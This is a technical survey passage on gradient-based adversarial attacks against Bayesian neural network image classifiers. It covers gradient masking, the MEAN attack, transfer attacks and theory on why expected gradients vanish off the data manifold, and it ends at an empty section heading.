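Athalye, Carlini and Wagner classify this kind of failure as gradient masking. They examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all of which were claimed to be robust against attackers with full access. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

BNNs can mask gradients through random sampling and through saturated outputs. In both cases the model is still vulnerable, but the attacker has poor information about the weakness. Choosing the average loss is a different mistake, because its gradient may be accurate but is the gradient of the wrong function. All three problems make the measured robust accuracy too high.

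Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list several signs that gradients are misleading:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attacker who sees only the outputs does better than one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the alteration doesn't succeed every time.
- Trying 100,000 or so random alterations finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.
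- A larger $\varepsilon$ doesn't make the attack more successful.

The third sign is particularly easy to check. With no limit on the alteration, an attacker could replace a picture of a 7 with a picture of a 1, so any correct attack must eventually succeed. But these checks can't prove that gradients are sound. An attack on the average loss may pass all of them on a BNN whose samples mostly agree, and still miss adversarial examples on the pictures where the samples disagree. Feng and colleagues also recommend watching the gradient values during the attack, since they should never shrink to zero.

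### What an attack costs

An attack with $S$ samples and $T$ steps needs $S\times T$ gradients per picture. Feng and colleagues used 10 samples and 40 steps, or 400 gradients per picture, where the same attack on an ordinary network needs 40. For the 10,000 pictures in the MNIST test set, that comes to 4 million gradients. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes an attack on a randomised defence that averaged 40 gradients at each step. The earlier attack it was meant to improve on ran for 200 steps, and at that length the new attack would need 8,000 gradients per picture.

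Such numbers are manageable for small image classifiers and soon become a burden for large ones, but they are still a poor defence. The researchers who proposed random resizing had dismissed an attack over many resizings as computationally impossible, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner carried it out a few months later. They argue that if two models are otherwise equally robust, one is not more robust because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. The extra computation matters mainly because researchers are tempted to use too few samples or steps, and then to report the failure of a weak attack as evidence that the model is robust.

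Reusing some of the samples saves computation. For their simulated objects, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues kept up to 80% of a batch of 40 random views from one step to the next. An attacker could do the same with networks sampled from a posterior, although reusing old samples brings back some of the risk of overfitting.

An attacker can target some randomised networks without sampling. *May the Noise be with you* (2023) derives an exact formula for the effect of random noise on the loss, which the attacker can differentiate in one backward pass. On MNIST, a single FGSM step with this gradient revealed weaknesses in a network that adds noise at prediction time. The method requires noise simple enough for such a formula. For a deep BNN with millions of random weights, an attacker would have to approximate the effect, and the errors could build up from layer to layer.

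*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) proposes predicting the gradient instead of calculating it. The predictor is $CH+v$, where $H$ is a vector of quantities the attacker already has, and the matrix $C$ and vector $v$ are fitted in advance. The paper proves that the least-squares fit has the smallest expected squared error of all predictors of this form, whatever the distribution of the gradients. In principle, an attacker could fit such a predictor to gradients from many sampled networks, which would average out much of the noise. But a predictor with a small squared error can still get the sign wrong for pixels with small gradients, and the proof doesn't establish how well the idea works on random weights.

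The MEAN attack takes the least compute because it doesn't sample weights. It replaces the posterior with one ordinary network whose weights are the posterior means, so it needs only one gradient per step.

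## Can one ordinary network stand in for the whole posterior?

Sampling gives an attacker a noisy estimate of the BNN's gradient, and the noise shrinks with more samples. The MEAN attack avoids sampling noise but has an error that extra computation can't remove, because a network with average weights computes a different function from the average of many networks. MEAN is therefore worth using when this error does less harm than the noise in a sampled gradient that takes similar computation.

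Däubener, Frank and colleagues proposed the attack in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), more for defenders than for attackers. A defender who compares many BNNs, or trains them on adversarial examples, has to attack thousands of images repeatedly, while an attacker may need only one adversarial example and can wait for it.

### How the attack works

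1. The attacker builds an ordinary network with the same layers as the BNN and sets each weight to its posterior mean.
2. The attacker runs FGSM on this network, which takes one backward pass:

$$\tilde x=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x,\mathbb{E}[w]),y)\big)$$

3. The BNN classifies the altered picture, and the attack succeeds only if the average prediction is wrong.

The first step requires white-box access, but with mean-field VI it needs no extra computation because training already produces a mean for every weight. Däubener and colleagues compare the idea to ordinary dropout, which keeps all the units at prediction time and rescales the weights to match their training average. TransferPGD+, a later attack by Feng and colleagues, also begins by attacking a BNN with its dropout switched off.

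Däubener and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner loss because their networks were often so confident that cross-entropy gave no gradient. Replacing the posterior with one network doesn't fix this, since ordinary networks saturate too. In *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020) measured how often gradients vanished on MNIST, meaning their length fell below $10^{-8}$. With one hidden layer of 512 units, the gradient vanished on 78% of test images for an ordinary network, 61% for a single network sampled by VI and 86% for one sampled by HMC. Averaging 15 networks raised the rate to 82% for VI and left it at 86% for HMC.

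### MEAN against sampled attacks

Däubener and colleagues trained two small convolutional networks with mean-field VI, one on MNIST and one on Fashion-MNIST. Each had two convolutional layers and one final dense layer. They made 1,000 adversarial examples at each of several values of $\varepsilon$ between 0.05 and 0.25, used 50 sampled networks for each prediction, and repeated everything 20 times. Their FGSM-5 is FGSM with five sampled networks, and their PGD-5 is PGD with five at each of its ten steps.

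MEAN was about as strong as FGSM-5 on MNIST and FGSM-7 on Fashion-MNIST. It was stronger than PGD-1 on both datasets and matched PGD-2 on Fashion-MNIST, but the other versions of PGD were stronger. The next table gives the time each attack took to convert one batch of images, averaged over 10,000 runs.

| Attack | Gradients per picture | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEAN | 1 | 88 ms | 107 ms |
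| FGSM-1 | 1 | 122 ms | 119 ms |
| FGSM-5 | 5 | 366 ms | 504 ms |
| FGSM-7 | 7 | 499 ms | 700 ms |
| PGD-1 | 10 | 699 ms | 1,068 ms |
| PGD-2 | 20 | 1,521 ms | 2,100 ms |
| PGD-15 | 150 | 8,507 ms | 14,771 ms |

At equal strength, MEAN was about 4.2 times as fast as sampled FGSM on MNIST and 6.5 times as fast on Fashion-MNIST. It was also slightly faster than FGSM-1, which has to draw its weights first.

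These classifiers, however, got only 95.6% of clean MNIST pictures and 72.0% of Fashion-MNIST right, well below the ordinary network of Feng and colleagues on MNIST and the BNN of Däubener and Fischer on Fashion-MNIST. They were trained for only five and ten passes through the data. A better-trained posterior might have a different spread of weights, which could raise or lower the number of samples that MEAN is equivalent to.

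PGD-1 used ten gradients and still lost to MEAN, which used one, probably because PGD takes the sign of each gradient before the steps add up and so discards its magnitude. This weakens Däubener and colleagues' argument that PGD approximates the average gradient well because it draws new networks at every step, so that even PGD-1 amounts to ten samples. On a pixel as noisy as those in the previous section's table of sample sizes, one sample achieves 8% of the possible effect and ten averaged samples achieve 25%. If PGD-1 takes ten steps of length $\varepsilon/10$ and the gradient stays roughly constant, it too achieves only 8%. PGD-1 can still gain from following the curve of the loss, but on noisy pixels it falls far short of ten averaged samples.

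Däubener and colleagues also compared gradients on 1,000 MNIST test images. For each image, they averaged 100 sampled gradients as a reference and counted how many pixels had the same sign in the gradient of the mean network. About 70% matched, a higher share than for gradients averaged over 1, 5 or 10 samples. The reference is noisy, so on a pixel like the one above, even the exact gradient would agree with its sign only 84% of the time.

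MEAN beat 10 samples by this measure, but as an attack on MNIST it was only about as effective as using five. A likely reason is that the two methods get the gradient's sign wrong on different pixels. Sampling noise mostly flips the sign where the average gradient is small, so those errors have little effect on the attack. The mean network's errors are systematic and can fall on pixels with large gradients, where a wrong sign weakens the attack more.

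For some pictures, all the entries were zero in the reference gradient, the gradient compared with it, or both. Däubener and colleagues suspect that this comes from the structure of the model. The flat region of the Carlini-Wagner loss is another possible cause.

They ran MEAN with FGSM throughout because PGD overfitted to the mean network, so its pictures fooled the BNN less often. A single step uses only the general direction in which the mean network's loss rises, and the BNN largely shares that direction. Each further step follows the mean network's loss surface more closely, including details that the BNN doesn't have. So adding steps, the usual way to strengthen an attack, doesn't work for MEAN, at least not without some precaution against overfitting.

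### Training on MEAN examples

Adversarial training mixes adversarial examples into the training data so that the network learns to classify them correctly. The network keeps changing during training, so new examples must be generated constantly, and an attack that takes little compute is most useful here. Däubener and colleagues converted each training batch into adversarial examples with probability 0.3. They trained separate BNNs with MEAN and with several versions of FGSM and PGD, then attacked them all with PGD-5 and PGD-15.

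Only the BNNs trained with PGD-5 and PGD-10 were consistently more robust than the one trained with MEAN, but they took longer to train. On MNIST, training took 134 seconds with MEAN, 592 with PGD-5 and 1,067 with PGD-10. On Fashion-MNIST, it took 336 seconds with MEAN, 1,871 with PGD-5 and 3,549 with PGD-10. Raising the share of adversarial batches above 30% would widen these gaps in training time.

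Training with MEAN took about as long as training with FGSM-1, the fastest sampled attack, which took 133 seconds on MNIST and 341 on Fashion-MNIST. Any advantage of MEAN over FGSM-1 therefore has to come from the strength of its adversarial examples. The measured robustness may be too high for all the training methods, because the final test used only ten-step PGD attacks on a BNN that tended to saturate. Däubener and colleagues recommend MEAN for early development, when a defender is comparing many designs, and the strongest available attack for training the final model. That seems sensible if designs rank roughly the same under MEAN as under the stronger attack, which they didn't check.

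### When the mean network is a good substitute

Mean-field VI is close to the best case for MEAN. Most modern networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. (Däubener and colleagues used a leaky version that outputs 1% of a negative input.) Suppose that for a given picture each unit is either on in all the sampled networks or off in all of them. Each logit is then a sum of products, and each product contains a pixel value and one weight from every layer, or a bias and the weights of the later layers. For a pixel $x$ that passes through two layers with weights $u$ and $v$, the average over the posterior is

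$$\mathbb{E}[v\,u\,x]=\big(\mathbb{E}[v]\,\mathbb{E}[u]+\mathrm{Cov}(v,u)\big)\,x$$

Mean-field VI makes all weights independent, so the covariance is zero. The mean network's logits then equal the average logits exactly, and their gradients are equal too. The remaining difference, between averaging logits and averaging probabilities, is small if the sampled networks mostly agree.

When a posterior has correlated weights, the mean network loses the covariance term. SWAG's Gaussian, for example, includes correlations between weights. An attacker could still build its mean network easily because, according to *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023), the Gaussian's centre is the average of the weights that training passed through.

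Units that switch on in some samples and off in others make the mean network differ from the average output, even when the weights are independent. For example, suppose a single unit $\mathrm{relu}(wx)$ has a Gaussian weight $w$ with mean 1. The mean network has slope 1 for positive $x$ and slope 0 for negative $x$. If the standard deviation of $w$ is 0.5, the average output has slopes of 1.004 and −0.004, so the mean network matches it closely. If the standard deviation is 2, the slopes are 1.40 and −0.40. An attacker using the mean network then gets a gradient of zero for negative $x$, although the average output still changes with $x$.

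MEAN should therefore work well when the standard deviations of the weights are small compared with their means. Mean-field VI doesn't guarantee this. A weight that the training data barely affect stays close to its prior, which in these experiments was a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

### When the mean network fails

The mean network fails completely in a small example with two peaks. The posterior gives $w=+1$ and $w=-1$ a probability of one half each, and the output is again $\mathrm{relu}(wx)$. For $x=3$, the first network outputs 3 and the second outputs 0, and for $x=-3$ the outputs are swapped. The average output is $|x|/2$, with a slope of $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$ everywhere except at zero. But the mean weight is 0, so the mean network outputs 0 for every $x$ and its gradient is always zero. FGSM therefore returns the input unchanged, while an attacker who samples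 both networks gets the right gradient.

The sampled networks in this example disagree, but the mean can fail even when they agree perfectly. Consider a network with two hidden units that outputs

$$f(x)=\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(-x)=x$$

The two hidden units have incoming weights $+1$ and $-1$, and the same outgoing weights. If we swap the units, all four weights change sign but the output is still $x$. Suppose the posterior puts probability 1/2 on each version. Every sample then computes the same function, so one sample would be enough for a perfect attack. But the mean of each weight is 0, so the mean network outputs 0 for every input.

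This happens with every exact posterior under the usual prior. Reordering the hidden units in a layer changes neither the function nor the prior probability, so all orderings are equally likely. A layer with 100 hidden units has 100! orderings. Averaging over all of them gives every unit in a layer the same mean weights, so the mean network behaves as if each hidden layer had one unit. Mean-field VI avoids the problem by fitting a single peak, so MEAN works better against it, although it approximates the posterior less accurately.

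HMC falls somewhere between these cases. In the long run it should visit all the reorderings, but a real run may stay near one of them throughout, and the mean of its samples could then be a usable network. Averaging over several runs would be risky, because Izmailov and colleagues found that the distributions of some weights differed between runs. Däubener and colleagues tested MEAN only on mean-field VI. Until someone tries it on HMC samples, a failure of MEAN against an HMC-trained BNN should be treated as very little evidence of robustness.

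*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) notes that ordinary training can be seen as replacing the posterior with a single point at its highest peak. For a Gaussian, that peak is also the mean. If the posterior has several peaks, the mean may lie in a valley between them, while the network at the top of one peak still classifies pictures properly. An attacker could therefore use one such network instead of the mean, or calculate a mean for each peak and attack these few networks together. Unlike MEAN, neither option is meant to represent the whole posterior, so the attack depends on how well adversarial examples transfer from one network to others.

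### Examples made on a separate network

Pang, Cheng and colleagues tested this kind of transfer in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks* (2021). They trained an ordinary convolutional network, made adversarial examples for it, and gave the same images to separately trained BNNs. All the models used the VGG-16 design, and the BNNs used several forms of variational inference. Some of the BNNs had random weights in every layer, and others only in the final classifier. The two datasets were German traffic signs in 43 classes and satellite images with or without an aircraft.

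The following accuracies are for $\varepsilon=0.10$, and the last column gives the range over six BNNs.

| Dataset and attack | Ordinary network | BNNs |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, PGD | 2.4% | 73–79% |
| Traffic signs, FGSM | 28.8% | 53–60% |
| Satellite images, PGD | 1.8% | 21–28% |
| Satellite images, FGSM | 45.4% | 56–63% |

Pang and colleagues conclude that BNNs are significantly more robust, even without adversarial training. But the comparison is unfair to the ordinary network, because the attacker had its exact gradients and knew nothing about the BNNs' weights. Some adversarial examples fail to transfer even between two ordinary networks, so the experiment needed a second ordinary network, unseen by the attacker, as a control. Gubri and colleagues found that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a 50-step attack on one ordinary network fooled another of the same design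 only 57.8% of the time.

The random weights may still account for some of the gap between the BNNs and the ordinary network, but the two causes can't be separated using these figures. Pang and colleagues suggest designing attacks specifically for BNNs in future work.

On traffic signs, PGD did far more damage than FGSM to the network it was aimed at and less damage to the BNNs. This is what we would expect if PGD's examples overfit to the target network, and it matches what Däubener and colleagues found with PGD on the mean network. PGD also changed the traffic signs slightly less on average, which could partly explain the weaker transfer. On the satellite images, however, PGD's examples transferred much better than FGSM's. More steps therefore don't always hurt transfer, and their effect seems to depend on the data and the networks.

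In an earlier experiment on MNIST, Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, ran FGSM on an independently trained convolutional network and tested the resulting images on four kinds of BNN, including Monte Carlo dropout and mean-field VI. The attack transferred easily, even though three of the four BNNs had no convolutional layers. Pang and colleagues found only partial transfer, so resistance to transferred examples can't be a general property of random weights.

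A separately trained ordinary network is a less informed substitute than the mean network, because its weights are not derived from the BNN's posterior. However, the attacker needs only similar training data to build it. Yuan and colleagues take an intermediate approach and train an ordinary network to imitate the BNN's outputs.

### Sampling a posterior to attack an ordinary network

Gubri and colleagues used a posterior for the opposite purpose. Their target is an ordinary network whose design and training data the attacker knows but whose weights are secret. Training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, so the attacker can treat the final weights as a random draw. Gubri and colleagues argue that this draw roughly follows the posterior. The best alteration $\delta$ then makes the true class as improbable as possible on average:

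$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p(w\mid D)}\big[p(y\mid x+\delta,w)\big]$$

An attacker facing a BNN has the same objective. The usual way to attack a secret network is to train one substitute and attack that, which replaces the expectation with a single network. Gubri and colleagues call this a crude approximation. Their experiments measure how much it weakens the attack, so they are also relevant to MEAN.

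They drew samples with cyclical stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (cSGLD), which adds noise to ordinary training and periodically raises the step size so that the weights leave one peak of the posterior and settle near another. The attack takes many small steps, as PGD does, but uses a different sampled network at each step, so the computation it needs doesn't grow with the number of samples. The next table shows how often 50 steps fooled a secret ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with $\varepsilon=4/255$.

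| Substitute | Passes through the training data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ordinary network | 130 | 57.8% |
| 2 ordinary networks | 260 | 74.3% |
| 5 ordinary networks | 650 | 92.8% |
| 15 ordinary networks | 1,950 | 98.3% |
| 15 cSGLD samples | 225 | 90.8% |

All five attacks used 50 gradients per picture, so the improvement from 57.8% to 90.8% came from spreading the gradients over different networks instead of taking them all from one. This suggests that PGD overfitted to the mean network because it took every gradient from that network, and that changing the network between steps, as PGD with resampling already does, is a simple remedy.

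When the attacker didn't know the target's design, Gubri and colleagues used four substitutes with designs different from the target's. Replacing four ordinary networks with four sets of cSGLD samples raised the success rate against ResNet-50 from 69.7% to 92.2%. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, where there was no gain against one network, VGG-19.

Attack success also depended on where the samples came from. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 76.6% to 81.6% when the sampler moved from its first posterior peak to its second, and then to 87.2% as it collected more samples around the second. On ImageNet, most of the improvement came from visiting new peaks. SWAG, which samples around a single solution, was efficient for the compute it used but less effective than the methods that visited several peaks. A single mean network doesn't capture the variation around a peak or the differences between peaks.

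This evidence about MEAN is indirect. The single network in these experiments was an ordinary trained one, and a posterior mean may well transfer better. The targets were also ordinary networks, and the attack took many steps, while MEAN takes one. Still, it would be surprising if one network were enough for a large BNN whose posterior had several peaks.

Later papers extend the sampling approach. *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023) draws a new set of substitute networks at each step, as if there were infinitely many. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* estimates a distribution over alterations as well as over weights. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (2024) applies posterior sampling to classifiers that recognise human actions from the movements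 of a skeleton.

No later paper appears to have tested MEAN by name. Däubener and Fischer went back to sampled gradients in their 2022 experiments, and *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) uses only versions of PGD, even though it evaluates BNNs trained with VI, the kind MEAN suits best. The evidence for MEAN's strength therefore still comes from two small networks and two easy datasets.

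MEAN takes so little compute that evaluators could reasonably run it anyway. A picture that fools the BNN is an adversarial example however the attacker found it. If MEAN finds more of these pictures than a sampled attack does, the sampled attack is too weak to support any claim of robustness.

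## Why might the expected gradient of a Bayesian network vanish?

Sampling more networks brings an attacker closer to the expected gradient, but this doesn't help if the expected gradient is zero. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Wicker and colleagues, 2020) argues that the expected gradient is zero in an idealised BNN, even though an attacker could use the gradient of any single sampled network. The argument depends on the shape of the data.

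An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, so each picture is a point in a 784-dimensional space. Most points in that space look like static, and the digits lie on or near a data manifold with far fewer dimensions. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that 153 straight-line directions account for 95% of the variance in MNIST, and 216 account for the same share in CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 values per picture. An attacker can move a picture along the manifold, towards other realistic pictures, or off it, where there are no training data.

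### Networks with opposite gradients

Suppose that a network has zero loss at every point of the manifold. The loss is then constant along the manifold, so any nonzero gradient must be perpendicular to it. If the manifold filled the whole space around a picture, the gradient there would be zero and a gradient-based attack would have no direction to follow. Such an attack can therefore work only where the manifold has fewer dimensions than the pixel space, though a picture on a low-dimensional manifold may still be safe.

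Next, Carbone and colleagues construct a second network that fits the data equally well but has the opposite gradient. They add a function to the first network's output that is zero everywhere on the manifold and slopes steeply enough off it to reverse the gradient. For example, suppose the data lie on the line $x_2=0$ and the network computes $x_1+3x_2$. Adding $-6x_2$ gives $x_1-3x_2$, which has the same value at every point on the line but the opposite slope in the $x_2$ direction. If the network is large enough, some other weight setting $w'$ produces this new function.

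The two networks agree on every possible training picture, so they have the same likelihood. Under a uniform prior they are also equally probable in the posterior, and their gradients $v$ and $-v$ cancel in the average. Carbone and colleagues conclude that, at almost every point of the manifold,

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p(w\mid D)}\big[\nabla_x L(f(x,w),y)\big]=0$$

The last step has a gap, because the two gradients may not be equally common even if every network has an opposite partner. Suppose four equally probable networks fit the data, one with slope +1 and three with slope −1. Each has a partner with the opposite slope, but the average slope is −0.5. The argument requires the weight settings with gradient $v$ to have the same total posterior probability as those with gradient $-v$. The same six researchers (Bortolussi and colleagues) later stated this condition and described the 2020 cancellation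 as a conjecture, which they then proved for a narrower case.

### The proof through Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The kernel, $K(x,x')$, gives the covariance between the values at inputs $x$ and $x'$. If all the weights of a BNN have independent Gaussian priors with suitable variances, the distribution over its outputs approaches a Gaussian process as the hidden layers become wider.

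This helps because the average prediction of a Gaussian process has a simple formula. For training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ with numerical labels $y_1,\dots,y_N$, it is

$$m(x)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}a_n K(x,x_n),\qquad a=\big(K(X,X)+\sigma^2 I\big)^{-1}y$$

Here $K(X,X)$ is the table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels. The coefficients $a_n$ don't depend on $x$, so the slope of $m$ depends on $x$ only through the slopes of the kernel.

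Bortolussi and colleagues assume that the data manifold is a linear subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin. Let $v$ be a direction at right angles to it, so that $v\cdot x=0$ for every $x$ in the subspace. If the kernel is a function $\kappa$ of the dot product of its two inputs, its slope in direction $v$ is

$$\kappa'(x\cdot x_n)\,(v\cdot x_n)=0$$

Every term in the sum is zero, so the average prediction has no slope off the subspace. The kernel of a wide, fully connected BNN also depends on $x\cdot x$. This adds a multiple of $2\,v\cdot x$ to the slope, which is zero as long as the picture under attack lies in the subspace too. A kernel that depends on the distance between two inputs works for a similar reason, since the difference between two points of the subspace is also in the subspace. (The theorem also allows sums of powers other than squares, but the argument in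 the proof works only for squares.)

In two-class classification, we average the function that the model later converts into a probability. This average is again a sum of kernels with fixed coefficients, so its slope is also zero.

Unlike the 2020 argument, this proof works for any amount of training data. Zero loss on the whole manifold is needed only to remove the gradient along the manifold. With limited data, that gradient may not be zero, so an attacker can still look for realistic pictures that the BNN gets wrong.

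### What the two results assume

| | 2020 argument | Later proof |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Infinite | Infinite, with several hidden layers growing in a way that produces a Gaussian process |
| Training data | Unlimited | Any amount, all on the manifold |
| Fit | Zero loss on the whole manifold | Zero loss only for the gradient along the manifold |
| Data manifold | Smooth almost everywhere | Linear subspace |
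| Prior | Uniform | Independent zero-mean Gaussians |
| Posterior | Exact | Exact |
| Task | Convex loss | Numerical labels with independent Gaussian noise, or two classes |
| Picture under attack | Almost any point on the manifold | Any point on the manifold |

There are also several technical assumptions. To obtain zero loss, Carbone and colleagues rely on earlier theorems about the training of very wide networks. These theorems require the following:

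- The inputs and the features that the network computes from them lie in closed, smooth spaces.
- The units are differentiable, and varied enough that only the zero function averages to nothing against all of them.
- The network is able to represent the target function.
- The distribution of inputs is not degenerate, presumably when measured on the manifold itself.
- Every batch consists of new examples, if training uses small batches.

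The later proof requires activation functions with bounded derivatives and a twice-differentiable kernel. Bortolussi and colleagues also assume that differentiation is a bounded operation, so that they can extend the result from the Gaussian process to wide BNNs. For classification, they assume that the kernels' coefficients stay bounded. ReLU units have no derivative at zero, so they use a generalised derivative there. They also prove more carefully that opposite pairs exist for smooth closed manifolds and smooth, bounded, non-constant activation functions, but the Gaussian-process proof doesn't use this result.

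The most restrictive assumptions are that the posterior is exact and that the data lie in a linear subspace. Bortolussi and colleagues expect approximate cancellation on curved manifolds too, because with many kernels only nearby training points affect a prediction, and a small piece of a curved surface is nearly flat. This is plausible, but they don't prove it. They also expect that the better variational inference approximates the posterior, the more it protects a BNN.

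### Weights that the training data leave alone

If the data lie in a linear subspace and the first layer is fully connected, the same conclusion holds without infinite width. The weights into each first-layer unit $j$ have a part along the subspace and a part $r_j$ perpendicular to it. For every image $x$ in the subspace, $r_j\cdot x=0$, so $r_j$ doesn't affect the predictions for the training data. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) reports that the posterior for $r_j$ is therefore the same as its prior.

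If the first-layer priors are independent zero-mean Gaussians with equal variance, $r_j$ is therefore centred on zero and independent of all the other weights. Let $c_j$ be the amount by which the loss changes per unit of input to unit $j$. At a picture in the subspace, $c_j$ depends only on the other weights, so the expected gradient off the subspace is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j c_j r_j\Big]=\sum_j\mathbb{E}[c_j]\,\mathbb{E}[r_j]=0$$

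The training data leave these weights undetermined, so the response to changes off the subspace varies randomly from one sampled network to the next. These responses average to zero, so the expected gradient cancels. Bortolussi and colleagues emphasise that their theorem concerns only this average and that the variance generally remains above zero.

The randomness is a problem when images are off the manifold for non-adversarial reasons, such as camera noise. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* therefore proposes a prior with very low variance in the directions that the training data don't cover. Each sampled network would then be less sensitive to changes in those directions, leaving less sensitivity for the average to cancel.

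Melamed and colleagues studied the same geometry in ordinary networks. They trained the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network on data in a linear subspace. Gradient descent changes each unit's weights only by adding multiples of training inputs, so the part at right angles to the subspace keeps its random starting value. Suppose that $k$ of the $m$ hidden units are active for a picture and that $\ell$ of the $d$ input dimensions are off the subspace. They prove that, with probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$, the gradient off the subspace has length at least

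$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

With half the units active and 80% of the dimensions off the subspace, this gives about 0.45. A large gradient doesn't guarantee that an adversarial example exists, so a second theorem shows that a small perturbation off the subspace changes the classification. It applies only when there are far more off-subspace dimensions than hidden units, and with 784 pixels it covers networks with at most three hidden units. Overall, the results still support the claim that a single network can fit the data well and be vulnerable off the manifold.

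Some of the cancellation may not be specific to Bayesian networks. If we train many ordinary networks from different random starting points, the weights that training leaves unchanged are again random, centred on zero and independent of the rest, so the expected gradient off the subspace is zero for this ensemble too. Carbone and colleagues accept that other ensembles probably have the same property, but they expect bootstrap ensembles, which train each network on a different resample of the data, to lack it because resampling varies the networks only along the manifold. That is true of resampling alone, but if each network also starts from new random weights, the networks vary off the manifold as well.

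Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, can also help a single network. It shrinks the off-subspace weights towards zero, and nothing in the training data counteracts this. Melamed and colleagues found that a strong enough penalty, or smaller starting weights, made their networks more robust to changes off the subspace.

### From the output to the loss

The proof of Bortolussi and colleagues is about the network's output, while an attacker differentiates the loss. They connect the two with the chain rule. For two classes, let $z$ be the true class's logit minus the other's and $p$ the true class's probability. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

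$$\nabla_x L=-(1-p)\,\nabla_x z$$

Assuming zero loss creates a problem. Cross-entropy is zero only if $p=1$, and the gradient of each individual network is then zero in all directions, so there is nothing to cancel. The same is true of any differentiable loss that can't be negative, because a point with zero loss is a minimum. The cancellation therefore matters only when the loss is small but not exactly zero, as it is in real networks before rounding.

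In that case, the result carries over from the logits to the loss most simply if all the sampled networks give a picture the same logit. The factor $1-p$ that multiplies the logit's gradient is then the same for every network, so if the logit gradients average to zero, the loss gradients do too. If the data lie in a linear subspace and the first layer is fully connected, the networks can give different logits, because their slopes perpendicular to the subspace are independent of their predictions on it.

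Carbone and colleagues state their theorem for the average loss, which is the weaker target for an attacker. The loss of the average prediction has the same gradient wherever every sampled network gives the true class the same probability, whether 1 or 0.95. Its gradient weights each network's own gradient by $p_s/\sum_r p_r$, where $p_s$ is the probability that network $s$ gives the true class. If these probabilities are equal, each of the $S$ networks has weight $1/S$, just as in the expected gradient, so switching to the better objective doesn't help the attacker. Once the picture moves off the manifold, the networks start to disagree and the two gradients differ.

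### Measurements of the gradients

Bortolussi and colleagues tested the theorem directly on an artificial problem with two inputs. The data lay on the line $x_1=x_2$, and the networks had to learn $2x_1^2/10-x_1$. They used HMC to train BNNs with one hidden layer, assuming three levels of label noise $\sigma$, and trained ordinary networks of the same sizes for comparison. The following table gives the average size of the slope perpendicular to the line, measured at 70 points on it.

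| | 16 units | 64 units | 512 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, σ = 0.4 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.013 |
| HMC, σ = 0.25 | 0.098 | 0.070 | 0.036 |
| HMC, σ = 0.1 | 0.113 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| Ordinary network | 0.434 | 0.261 | 0.123 |

The slope along the line stayed between 1.2 and 1.3 for BNNs of all widths, so only the slope off the line shrank. The widest BNNs had the smallest slopes off the line, which fits the theorem, but at σ = 0.4 the average rose slightly from 16 to 64 units.

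Width may not be the cause, however. If the first-layer priors have equal variance, the exact expected slope is zero even with 16 units, and the values in the table must come from HMC samples that are too few or don't represent the posterior well. Comparing a single ordinary network with a BNN, which averages over many networks, also favours the BNN. An average over ordinary networks trained from different starting points would have been a better control.

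Carbone and colleagues used HMC to train BNNs on the half-moons dataset, whose points form two interlocking crescents. They varied the hidden layers from 32 to 512 units and the training set from 5,000 to 15,000 points, drew 250 posterior samples for each BNN, and kept only the models with over 80% accuracy. At 100 test points, both components of the expected gradient shrank as the networks and training sets grew. But they plotted only the averaged gradients, so the plot doesn't show how much of the decline came from cancellation. A larger network with more data may also have a lower loss, which shrinks the gradient of each sampled network.

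Their experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST do compare the average gradient with the gradients of single networks. The HMC networks had two hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about 1.8 million weights. The researchers averaged the gradients of increasing numbers of sampled networks on 1,000 test images and plotted all 784 components of the average for each image. Single networks had gradients well away from zero, but the components of the average shrank as more networks were included and settled near zero by about 100. They shrank faster with HMC than with VI, and Bortolussi and colleagues later found that they also reached a smaller value with HMC. Both papers attribute this to the extra approximations in VI, but the VI networks also had a different design, which may explain part of the difference.

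Some of this shrinking would happen with any noisy gradients. If a component has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ over the posterior, the typical size of its average over $S$ samples is

$$\sqrt{m^2+\frac{s^2}{S}}$$

If a component has $m=0.1s$, the typical size of its average falls from about $s$ with one sample to $0.14s$ with 100, then levels off at $0.1s$. An attacker with 100 samples would still get the sign of the mean right 84% of the time, even though the drop looks much like a vanishing gradient on a plot. Small averages therefore show that the sampled gradients vary a lot, without establishing that the mean is zero or useless to an attacker.

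### Accuracy and robustness across 1,000 networks

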